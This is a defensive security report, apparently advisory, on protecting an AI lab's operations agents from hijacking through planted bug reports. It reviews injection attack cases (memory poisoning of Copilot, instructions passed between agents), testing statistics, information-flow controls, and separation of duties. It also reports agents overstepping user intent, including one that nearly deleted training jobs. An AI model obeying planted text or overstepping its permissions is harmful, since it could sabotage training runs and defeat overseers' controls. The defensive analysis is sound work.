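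A rate of 0.3% sounds small, but an outsider can post many bug reports. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The 78% figure is roughly the worst case that the tests failed to rule out, and the true rate may be much lower. To bring that worst case down to 5% for 500 attempts, the laboratory would need to run about 29,000 tests without a successful attack. Automated attackers make that feasible, since Shade made 8,000 attempts on each model in the coding tests.

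The upper bound on the attack success rate depends on whether the test attempts are independent. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded when its strongest safeguards were on. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.27%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would effectively contain only 110 trials, and the bound would be 2.7%.

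The same test with the safeguards off suggests that outcomes do cluster. The 29 successful attacks fell in 10 scenarios, while independent successes at that rate would have been spread over about 26. In an earlier result of this kind, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported it under a headline saying that the model may have solved the problem, but by the more cautious count, the result is compatible with an attack success rate of just over 2%.

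Clustering can also work against the attacker. If the attempts had been independent, the 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5 in 2025 would have grown to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, so attacks apparently kept failing in some scenarios however often the attacker tried. The laboratory should therefore treat the 500-attempt calculation as a warning about scale, not a precise estimate. But it can't assume that attackers will run out of ideas, because successes in the large competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end.

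A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. The calculation treats the 1,000 tests as a sample, so it covers only further attacks from the same source, and an attacker is free to use a different one. For example, the original Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of 8,000 attempts, so the sampling error was small. The stronger Shade then succeeded 90.93% of the time on the same 40 scenarios. More tests with the original Shade would have made the 2.68% estimate more precise but no closer to 90.93%.

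### What the laboratory can learn from vetting

Vetting can establish where an agent came from. The laboratory can record who trained the model, check that the agent is running the approved version, and list the instructions, tools and filters around it. These facts remain true until someone changes the model or its setup, and they help against tampered models and backdoors but do little against a planted bug report.

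Testing can also show which of several agents is harder to hijack. The laboratory should test its complete agent, with its real instructions and tools, in copies of past repair jobs. Testers would plant text wherever outsiders could, including in bug reports, log files and the repair notes that agents leave for each other. They should try to make the agent quietly change a training configuration, the harm the laboratory fears, and count every such change whether or not the agent reports it. Some testers should know the agent's instructions, as a well-informed attacker would.

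If attacks succeed against one model in 30 of 40 scenarios and against another in 4, the laboratory has a good reason to choose the second. But a different attacker can reverse the ranking. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade attacker and worse against the stronger version. Testing with several unrelated attackers would make the choice more reliable.

Finally, testers may find faults that nobody was looking for. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact let the model reason before acting, because a default setting had changed without the testers noticing. In the computer-use test, the figure for Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, with the setting corrected and the fallback to older models in place. Failing to find a fault like this is only weak evidence that there are none.

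None of this gives the laboratory what a clearance gives an employer, because a single document is unlikely to make a loyal engineer change sides but could hijack an agent that passed its tests. An agent's next action depends on both its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and everything it has just read. The weights stay the same until someone replaces them, which makes a model more dependable than a person in one respect, but each new document creates a combination that no tester has tried. An attacker can write that document after the tests are over, with access to the published results.

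So a good result can justify choosing one model over another, and a bad one can justify refusing access. But if an agent reads text from strangers, a good result can't justify letting it edit training configurations unchecked. That permission has to depend on what the agent could do if an attack succeeded, which the laboratory can limit by design.

### When to test again

Martin and Mercer warn that an AI system may gain new risks if an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original. They also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep modifying a system's instructions until its behaviour changes. For the operations agents, the laboratory should repeat the hijacking tests after any of these events:

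- **A new model version.** This includes updates that the provider makes on its own schedule.
- **A change to the provider's settings or filters.** A new default, or a new rule for passing requests to another model, can alter the results even if the model's name stays the same.
- **Edits to the agent's instructions.** Small edits add up, so the laboratory should compare the current text with the version it tested.
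- **A new tool, permission or source of text.** An agent that starts to read research papers has a new route for attacks, and one that gains access to another folder can do more damage.
- **A change to memory.** This includes what the agents save, how long they keep it and which other agents can read it.
- **A new attack method or a stronger automated attacker.** The agent has not changed, but the old result no longer describes the threat.
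- **A hijacking or a near miss.** An incident at another organisation that uses the same model should count too.

The laboratory also needs to retest on a regular schedule, because it will not hear about every change or new attack. Monthly tests would be reasonable while Gray Swan holds a new round of its competition every month or two. The first three events on the list affect all 200 copies at once, so the laboratory should first try the change on a few agents that have no access to real training jobs. If the provider makes the change without warning, the agents can go back to proposing repairs for engineers to carry out until the new test results are in.

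## Limiting what an agent can reach after it reads untrusted content

Since tests can't rule out a hijacking, the laboratory also has to limit what its operations agents can do if they are hijacked. Organisations already limit what their staff can reach, usually according to each person's job, but an agent can become unreliable in the middle of a task, as soon as it opens a file.

### Why a fixed role is too coarse

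To read a secret file, an intelligence officer must have the right security clearance and must need the file for current work. The second condition is called need to know. Companies more often use role-based access, in which administrators attach permissions to a job, such as payroll clerk, and everyone who holds the job receives them. Both apply least privilege to limit the harm one corrupt employee can do.

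A person's access role can stay the same for months because people rarely change sides from one document to the next, but an agent can be hijacked by a single document. If an operations agent's role lets it edit training configurations, it can sabotage them once hijacked. Forbidding all such edits would also block the ones the agent could have made safely before it read untrusted content.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against checking an agent's permissions only at start-up, but more frequent checks aren't enough by themselves. In the laboratory, a fresh check would show that the agent's account is allowed to edit the configuration, as it was that morning. The check also has to cover what the agent has read since then.

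### The low-water-mark rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the US non-profit MITRE, described a rule that does this. Every file and every running program has an integrity level, which indicates how far others can rely on it. When a program reads a file with a lower level than its own, it drops to that level:

new program level = min(program level, file level)

The program may then write to a file only if

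program level ≥ file level

The program's level marks the lowest point it has reached, which gives the low-water-mark rule its name.

Suppose the laboratory uses two levels, 1 for material that only its own staff can write and 0 for anything an outsider could have written. An agent starts a repair at level 1, on an engineer's instructions. It reads the training configuration, which is also at level 1, so its level doesn't change. Then it opens the bug report, which is at level 0, and drops to that level. It can still write to a scratch file at level 0, but the system blocks it from editing the configuration.

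The procedure doesn't depend on whether the report is hostile, so an attacker can't defeat it with better wording. But the agent also loses its rights after reading a harmless report. The level never rises within a session, so an agent that reads widely will soon be unable to write to anything important. To avoid this, the laboratory can start a new session for each task, as long as nothing untrusted carries over from the last one.

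The rule protects against corruption but not theft, since an agent at level 0 can still read secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It says an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: the ability to process untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised.

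The operations agents have all three. Meta gives examples of how to remove one. An internal coding agent keeps its access to production systems and its ability to change them, but a filter checks who wrote each text before the agent can read it. A web research agent can read anything and send requests anywhere, but it works in an isolated browser with little private data. An agent can also change which two it has partway through a session. For instance, it can search the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. This change has to be one-way, because whatever the agent read on the internet is still in its context.

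Counting three properties is easier than assigning a level to every file, but the count depends on what is considered a sensitive system. Cline's issue-sorting agent could reach the publishing keys through the shared cache, though Cline's maintainers could reasonably have thought it had no access to a sensitive system. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

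### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested what amounts to the low-water-mark rule on an ordinary agent. The software labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and blocks important actions once the conversation contains anything untrusted. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against the agent without the rule and none succeeded with it. But when there was no attack, the rule reduced the average share of tasks completed from 84% to 42%.

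Newer designs recover some of the lost work by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and uses tools and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works. Suppose an engineer in the laboratory asks an agent to find the public bug report that matches a failed job and apply the setting the report recommends.

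1. The planning model receives the engineer's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that will fetch the error, search for the report, extract the recommended setting and edit the configuration. It has not seen any report.
2. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the report and stores it with a label recording its source and who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the report to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the setting in a fixed format, such as a name and a number.
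4. The interpreter labels the setting as coming from an outside report.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, the values and their labels against the laboratory's policy. If the policy bars outside values from training configurations, it refuses the edit.

A planted passage can corrupt the setting in step 3, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the passage. Only step 5 can stop the corrupted setting, and only if someone has written the right policy. Without that policy, the interpreter writes the outsider's number into the file.

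In this example the refusal comes at the end, after the agent has spent time and computing power. Nikolaou and colleagues' own system checks the whole program before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the planning model, which can try again. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs.

Costa and colleagues' full design, FIDES, also hides untrusted text from the planner, but lets it ask the quarantined model questions with restricted answers, such as yes or no. A false "yes" could mislead the planner, but it is too short to contain new instructions. In an evaluation that left out restricted answers, FIDES still completed 50% of tasks and stopped every attack.

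### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo in its original tests, with comparable task performance. Two tests from autumn 2026 support the claim about attacks but found larger drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that keep the agent's task but change one of its details.

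| Test | Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 2025 | None | 152 | 84% |
| | Reading untrusted text blocks important actions | 0 | 42% |
| | FIDES | 0 | 50% |
| Teams of agents, October 2026 | None | 12.9% | Baseline |
| | CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points below baseline |
| Altered details, November 2026 | None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| | Limits on tool use (a system called Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
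| | CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured task completion on a separate set of industrial maintenance problems. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points on average. Most failures arose because the planning model had to write its whole program before seeing any data and couldn't add a step when the data required one. Better models may write programs that anticipate more possibilities. The attack figures provide little evidence about how much CaMeL helps the newest models, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any step 5 policies, so they tested only whether an outsider could change the sequence of actions.

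Zhang and colleagues' attacks are closer to what the laboratory fears. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The order record lists an authorised refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence claiming $1,074.99. An agent that accepts the claim still does its assigned task with the right tool, but refunds the wrong amount. Progent hardly helped, because the agent needed the refund tool. An operations agent allowed to edit configurations poses the same problem.

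CaMeL let only 1.3% of these attacks succeed because its policies accepted amounts and recipients only from trusted fields. The same policies blocked most ordinary work, and the agent finished only 13% of its tasks. The low attack rate is partly a result of this, since an agent that completes fewer tasks gives an attacker fewer chances. A less restrictive defence, which removes suspicious instructions before the agent reads them, kept task completion at 98.0% and let 6.6% of attacks through. It did worse against false statements about the current situation, which succeeded 12.1% of the time. Such a filter is worth having, but the laboratory should not rely on it to protect a training run.

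Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons with an unprotected agent miss the main benefit, because in practice a person has to approve such an agent's important actions. They therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that had to ask before every important action finished 24.3% of tasks alone. FIDES finished 50.1%, and a version whose planner knew the security rules finished 59.1%. This comparison is fairer for the laboratory, which would otherwise have to check every edit.

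Kolluri and colleagues also let a person endorse a document once, which restores the agent's full rights. For a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. For bug reports, the risk would outweigh the saved effort, because an engineer who overlooked one planted passage would be approving everything the agent did afterwards.

### Splitting the operations agent's job

At present each of the laboratory's operations agents can:

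- read bug reports and research papers from outside;
- read job logs, data files and training configurations;
- run commands on the cluster;
- write to folders that training jobs read;
- edit training configurations;
- start jobs, with settings that override the configuration;
- save repair notes and read those of other agents.

The first two rights both expose an agent to untrusted content. The table shows how each of the other rights makes that exposure dangerous.

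| Reading untrusted content, plus | What a planted document could do | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing configurations | Have the agent make the change directly | Refuse the edit once the agent has read untrusted content |
| Starting jobs | Have the agent override a setting at launch | Make jobs take training settings only from the protected file |
| Writing to shared folders | Have the agent alter a file that the job loads | Let training jobs read only folders that these agents can't write to |
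| Running commands | Have the agent change the file without using the editing tool | Enforce the limits in the operating system, on a separate machine |
| Saving notes | Have another agent make the change in a later session | Keep the label of the original source on every note |

The fourth row is easy to overlook because a rule built into the editing tool does not apply to a command that bypasses it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compared two versions of a protective system that differed only in whether the operating system confined the agent. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time without confinement and 7.7% with it.

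With all five restrictions added, the existing agents could do little after reading their first bug report. The laboratory can keep more of their usefulness by dividing the work among three kinds of agent.

**Investigators** read bug reports, papers and logs, and reproduce faults on disposable machines. They cannot write to the cluster or connect to anything outside the laboratory. The laboratory copies public bug reports into an internal store, since an agent that searched the web for an error message could reveal what the laboratory was working on. At the end of an investigation, the agent fills in a form with a fault code and one of a few standard repairs. Any explanation in its own words goes only to an engineer.

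**Repairers** receive the form but never see the report, the logs or the explanation. Software fills in the job number and rejects any entry that is not on the list. A repairer can restart a job from its last saved state, move it to another machine or give it more memory. These settings are in a separate file from the training configuration, which repairers can't edit. An ordinary program could do most of this work, and the laboratory should use one where it can.

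**Configuration editors** can change training configurations, but they read only those configurations and requests that engineers have typed. For example, an editor might make the same approved change in 40 files. If an engineer pastes in part of a bug report and marks it as outside text, the editor loses write access. Software can't reliably recognise unmarked pasted text.

With this division, no agent can both read an outside document and change a training configuration. An outsider could still mislead an investigator into choosing the wrong standard repair, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. That could cause needless restarts and delay a run, but it would not alter what the model learns. After two failed repairs, the job should go to an engineer. An engineer who believed the investigator's explanation could still make the configuration change the outsider suggested,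 so the plan depends on a person checking that explanation.

### Work that becomes slower or impossible

Restarts and hardware faults, which need no change to the training configuration, could be handled almost as quickly as before. Repairs that do change the configuration have to wait for an engineer. If there were 30 of these a day and each took ten minutes to check, they would take up five hours of staff time. Jobs that needed such a repair overnight might sit idle until morning.

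Agents could no longer carry out an unfamiliar repair by following the instructions in a report. Costa and colleagues found the same limitation in their banking tasks, many of which told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked these tasks by design, because a rule that allowed them would also allow a planted file to direct the agent.

The laboratory's agents would also no longer be able to repair live runs by trial and error. An agent couldn't change a setting, read the new log and adjust the setting again, because the log may contain outside text. It could do this on a small copy of the job and send the result to an engineer, but some faults appear only at full scale. Agents would also learn less from one another, because an investigator's detailed notes could not reach a configuration editor.

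These losses will create pressure for exceptions, especially when an expensive run has stopped. A rule that restored all of one agent's old rights for urgent repairs would undo the plan, because an attacker could choose when to trigger it by planting a report of a fault that stops important jobs.

### Credentials, identity and memory

Dividing the work achieves little if an investigator can find a key that gives access to the training configurations. Each key should expire when its task ends, and it should stop working for protected files as soon as the agent reads something untrusted. It is safest for the interpreter to hold the key and use it only for calls it has approved, so that the agent has no key to reveal.

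An approval can also remain valid after it is no longer needed. Jing's system at first blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, but it blocked all of them once approvals were made single-use. In the laboratory's logs, this failure would appear as a key or approval used for two jobs, after a task had closed, or from an unexpected machine. Repairs that stop halfway are a sign that keys expire too soon. Staff may then avoid the interruptions by extending every key's life, until keys last for weeks. Short-lived keys don't stop a hijacking that begins and ends within one task.

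The laboratory must also decide whose permissions an agent uses. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing what the holder is allowed to do there, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. If an outsider hijacks an agent that uses an engineer's account, the logs will show edits under the engineer's name that the engineer can't explain.

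An agent with its own account leaves a clearer record, but staff might use it to make changes that their own permissions forbid. A sign of this would be an edit that the agent was allowed to make but the person who requested it was not. The laboratory can give each agent its own identity, record who set the task, and allow an action only if the agent's role, that person's permissions and the task all permit it. The low-water-mark rule then removes some of the remaining rights as the agent reads untrusted content.

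An agent's saved notes can defeat limits placed on it after it reads untrusted content. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document at the user's request, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Any reply caused it to save a malicious instruction, which affected later conversations. In those conversations, the instruction came from Copilot's own memory, which a system may treat as trusted.

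The laboratory should therefore give each note the lowest level of anything the agent that wrote it had read, and lower the level of any agent that opens the note. Deleting notes after each repair, unless an engineer chooses to keep them, would reduce the number that need labels. If a label goes missing, the first sign may be a strange edit from an agent that read no outside text in that session. Investigators would then have to look for a note with no recorded source.

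Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A planted instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The second agent included it in its request to the third. The third treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the summary to an outsider. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of the group once any tool returns untrusted text.

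Their remedy sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. It stopped the remaining 0.2% of attacks and reduced completed tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. The form that investigators pass to repairers serves a similar purpose in the laboratory. Engineers can test it by putting a harmless, distinctive phrase in a copy of a bug report and searching for it in everything the repairers and configuration editors receive.

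## Separating duties between agents and people

Even with the laboratory's three-way split, an engineer who accepts a hijacked investigator's recommendation can make the outsider's change by hand. Requiring a second approval before the change takes effect would reduce this risk, but it helps less if the text that misled the first party could also mislead the second.

### The two-key principle

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compared it to a lock with two keys. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct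 command. Its protection against deception makes it relevant to hijacked agents, which have been tricked and need not be disloyal.

Accountants have a similar rule, which David Clark and David Wilson brought into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). When a company buys goods, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment. An employee who invents an order will have no delivery to match it. Because employees who collude can defeat this arrangement, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people for each operation at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

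Separation of duties and dual authorisation both appear in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53), a catalogue of controls. Under control AC-5, organisations must identify the duties of "individuals" that need separating, and keep the people who administer access from also administering audits. Dual authorisation, also called two-person control, is a related control that requires two authorised people to approve selected commands. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. NIST has also announced *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, including systems of one or several agents.

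All of these rules assume that subverting one party does not subvert the other. This is usually reasonable for people, because a state that has bribed one engineer still has to find and bribe a second, and each approach could expose the plot. But a single document can mislead two agents.

### How agents can undo the separation

Suppose the laboratory had one agent, the maker, write configuration changes and another, the checker, approve them. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that describes financial firms dividing work this way, with one agent preparing transactions and another validating them.

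If the maker and the checker are copies of the same model, a passage that manipulates one will probably manipulate the other, even if the checker has its own account and instructions. NIST counts two file-filtering programs as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. The nearest equivalent for agents would be models from different developers. Even these are only partly independent, since in Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks people wrote for some models often worked on others.

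The planted text can also reach the checker. The checker needs to know why a setting should change, so the maker attaches the bug report, which contains the passage that hijacked the maker. Attaching only a summary is safer, but the summary may repeat the outsider's instruction. The laboratory therefore has to balance giving the checker enough evidence to judge the change against the risk that the evidence will hijack the checker too.

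Agents may also approve one another's requests. According to an analysis by the risk-management company Kovrr that Jing quotes, separation of duties works because people can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other." Suppose any of the laboratory's agents could approve a change, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad one. A hijacked agent that asked 20 others in turn would have a 64% chance of getting a bad change approved. To prevent this, the laboratory should have a program choose the checker, allow only one decision per request, and let only a person reopen a rejected request.

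The last failure can occur even when the rules require two people. One engineer asks an assistant agent to draft a configuration change. A second engineer asks the same assistant whether the change is safe, or lets it press the approval button. The log lists two engineers, but the same agent drafted the change and judged it. Requiring the engineer to touch a physical security key for each approval prevents an agent from approving anything by itself, but the second engineer can still rely on the agent's opinion.

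ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using separate agents to coordinate, read and act, with strict limits on what passes between them. They also recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, but warn that a single compromised agent can exploit a system based on consensus. Agreement protects well against random mistakes, because different agents are unlikely to make them at the same moment, but less well against an attacker who can give all the agents the same text.

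### How a common cause changes the odds

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters so much. Suppose the maker follows planted text in 5% of attacks, and the checker wrongly approves a bad change 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of attacks, or 1 in 400. Now suppose that half of each agent's failures have a common cause, such as a passage that misleads every copy of the model. That cause alone defeats both agents in 2.5% of attacks. The other failures are still independent, so the total is

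0.025 + (0.025 × 0.025) ≈ 2.6%

or about 1 in 39, which is ten times as often. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If p is the failure rate of each check and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table applies the formula, and its equivalent for three checks, to several values of β. Each check fails 5% of the time.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two checks fail | All of three checks fail |
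|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| Half | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

When half of the failures have a common cause, a third check of the same kind achieves almost nothing. The laboratory would gain far more by reducing that share from 50% to 10% than by adding a third agent, or even by using ten agents.

The laboratory can measure how often its checks fail together. It could run hijacking tests on the maker, keep the cases in which the maker failed, and pass those changes to the checker with everything it would normally see. The checker would fail in 5% of these cases if the failures were independent, and in 51% in the example where half the failures have a common cause. A test that used only unrelated bad changes would miss the common cause and understate the checker's failure rate in these cases by a factor of about ten. The result would be provisional,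 since an attacker who learns about the checker can look for text that hijacks both agents.

### A checker made of fixed code

Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise any mechanism that several users share and depend on. For the laboratory, that suggests using a checker that isn't a language model. Jing built and tested such a system with four roles. The agent plans an action, and a policy gate made of ordinary code allows it, refuses it or asks a person. A separate program, the executor, carries out what the gate has allowed. An auditor later reviews the records.

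The gate follows 17 written rules. The agent can submit a structured form naming the operation and the files involved, so the gate needn't interpret a free-form command. The gate makes the same decision on the same form whichever model sent it, and the agent can't sway that decision with a persuasive explanation because the gate doesn't process explanations.

Jing assumes that an agent may already be hijacked and tests what happens after it proposes an action. The 313 test cases consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults in the system itself. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system with progressively more protection. The table gives results for four versions. "Effective attack success" is the share of disguised operations that the system permitted, excluding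 five that could never have run.

| Version | Effective attack success | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| The full layer of roles and checks | 30.8% | 0% |
| The full layer with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which limits what the agent's programs can access, made a large difference because it restricts what a command does, regardless of how the command looks. It was also the only part that blocked ordinary work, refusing six of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox's boundary was narrower. A laboratory that gave the gate and the sandbox the same boundary might avoid many of these refusals.

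The 7.7% figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks on the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable test took effect, or 7.6%. But they were not the five that the model had predicted, so the percentages match this closely partly by luck. Comparing results with the real sandbox on and off gives firmer evidence of its value. Turning it on stopped 45 of 88 attacks and let through none that had failed without it.

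Jing also tried the simplest alternative, telling the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. With this instruction, three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) judged 150 of the cases five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. GPT-6 Astra treated a bare request to execute something as authorisation. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 49% to 71% of the cases.

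The scoring may somewhat understate how well the instruction works in practice. Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission because a hijacked agent working alone might grant its own request. If a person answered those requests, they would presumably refuse some of the operations. The result still shows that the instruction isn't enough on its own, since the attacker has hijacked the system that receives it.

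### What an approval should cover

Suppose an engineer approves a file of configuration changes called "fix-412". If the approval covers only the name, a hijacked agent can replace the contents before the executor uses the file. Jing's first version had this kind of weakness because it checked that the agent's stated intention had not changed, but did not check the file that would run. In a live test, two of seven attempts to alter a file after approval deleted a decoy that the system should have protected.

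The solution is to tie each approval to the exact bytes of the file. The gate calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. The executor recalculates it just before running the file and stops if the two don't match. After Jing made this change, none of the seven attempts worked. Across all cases of this kind, the executor's check raised the share the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

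Each approval should also work only once. A change that was right for one job may harm a later one, even if every byte is the same. In Jing's final design, the executor itself records that it has used an approval, so a failure in a later step can't make the approval valid again.

These records also have to stay complete under heavy use. When two programs wrote to Jing's ledger at the same time, 9.7% of the entries were lost, and with eight programs, 31.3% were lost. Jing stopped the losses by making the programs take turns, but each entry then took about four and a half times as long. With 200 agents at work, the laboratory would need to test the ledger under that load before trusting it to show which approvals remain unused.

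Jing works alone, built both the system and the test, and ran everything on one Windows computer. The test also exposed four faults in the system, which Jing repaired, so new attacks might find others. These are reasons to treat the percentages as rough, but the comparison with and without the sandbox is still persuasive.

Two other limits matter more to the laboratory. First, the experiment separates a model from fixed code, which is the easiest separation to defend, and leaves out collusion between agents, so it doesn't show how well one agent checks another. Second, a fixed rule can't detect whether a permitted change is wise. If the rules allow a learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step adjusts the model) within a certain range, the gate will accept any value in that range, including one that an outsider chose to slow the run.

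### Keeping planted text from the checker

The laboratory may still want a model as an additional check, because a model can consider context that fixed rules ignore. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a way to reduce the reviewing model's exposure to an attack. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions of Claude Code, a coding agent, before they run. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Software removes the agent's explanations and all output from its tools, so a planted bug report never reaches the reviewer directly.

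The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion. The sample of 52 is small and consists of mistakes by overeager agents, so the miss rate for hijackings could be quite different.

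Anthropic also found that when one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it. A reviewer who looks only at the second agent would therefore consider the task authorised, even if no user had requested it. Auto mode checks each task when an agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back. The laboratory's form for passing work from investigators to repairers needs a similar check, with the engineer's original request attached.

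This design is best at stopping actions that are plainly harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer stopped one of the company's own agents from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A subtle edit to a training configuration is harder to catch, because the reviewer would see that an engineer had asked for a repair and that the agent wanted to change a setting, but not that the new value came from a stranger. The reviewer and the agent are also both Claude models, so they may share misjudgements that hiding the planted text from the reviewer doesn't remove.

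### How carefully people approve

A human approver shares no weights with the agent and won't obey an instruction just because it appears in a bug report. A person who is paying attention is therefore the most independent check available. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with those requests turned off. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate isn't proof that people are careless.

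Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

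Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes couldn't damage anything they cared about, so they may have been less careful than engineers protecting an expensive training run. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because it stayed the same throughout.

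A rough comparison of the counts also suggests that the two checks were not independent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Requiring both approvals would have reduced the number that got through only from 116 to 110, so a routine click adds very little to a good automated check.

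Poor information makes the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user let actions through automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but did not explain what it would do to the files. Users who faced hundreds of such requests in a session tended to allow everything.

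*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, likewise suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The fact that engineers always say yes may therefore be a poor reason for the laboratory to relax a rule. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that developers who watch an agent's output closely pay less attention to its requests for approval. If so, the laboratory shouldn't assume that the engineer supervising an agent is also the best person to approve its changes.

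People seem to push back more when asked to approve a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste, such as a preference for a different programming method, so the figure doesn't measure security, but it does suggest that people read plans before they answer.

### Asking less often

If each of the laboratory's 200 agents asked for permission ten times a day, and an engineer spent one minute on each request, reviewing them would take about 33 hours of engineers' time every day. Engineers would end up spending less than a minute on each request, so the laboratory has to choose a few actions that justify careful review and handle the rest with fixed rules and limited access.

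ASD's ACSC and its partners say system designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. They suggest requiring approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting systems, connecting to outside networks and deleting critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

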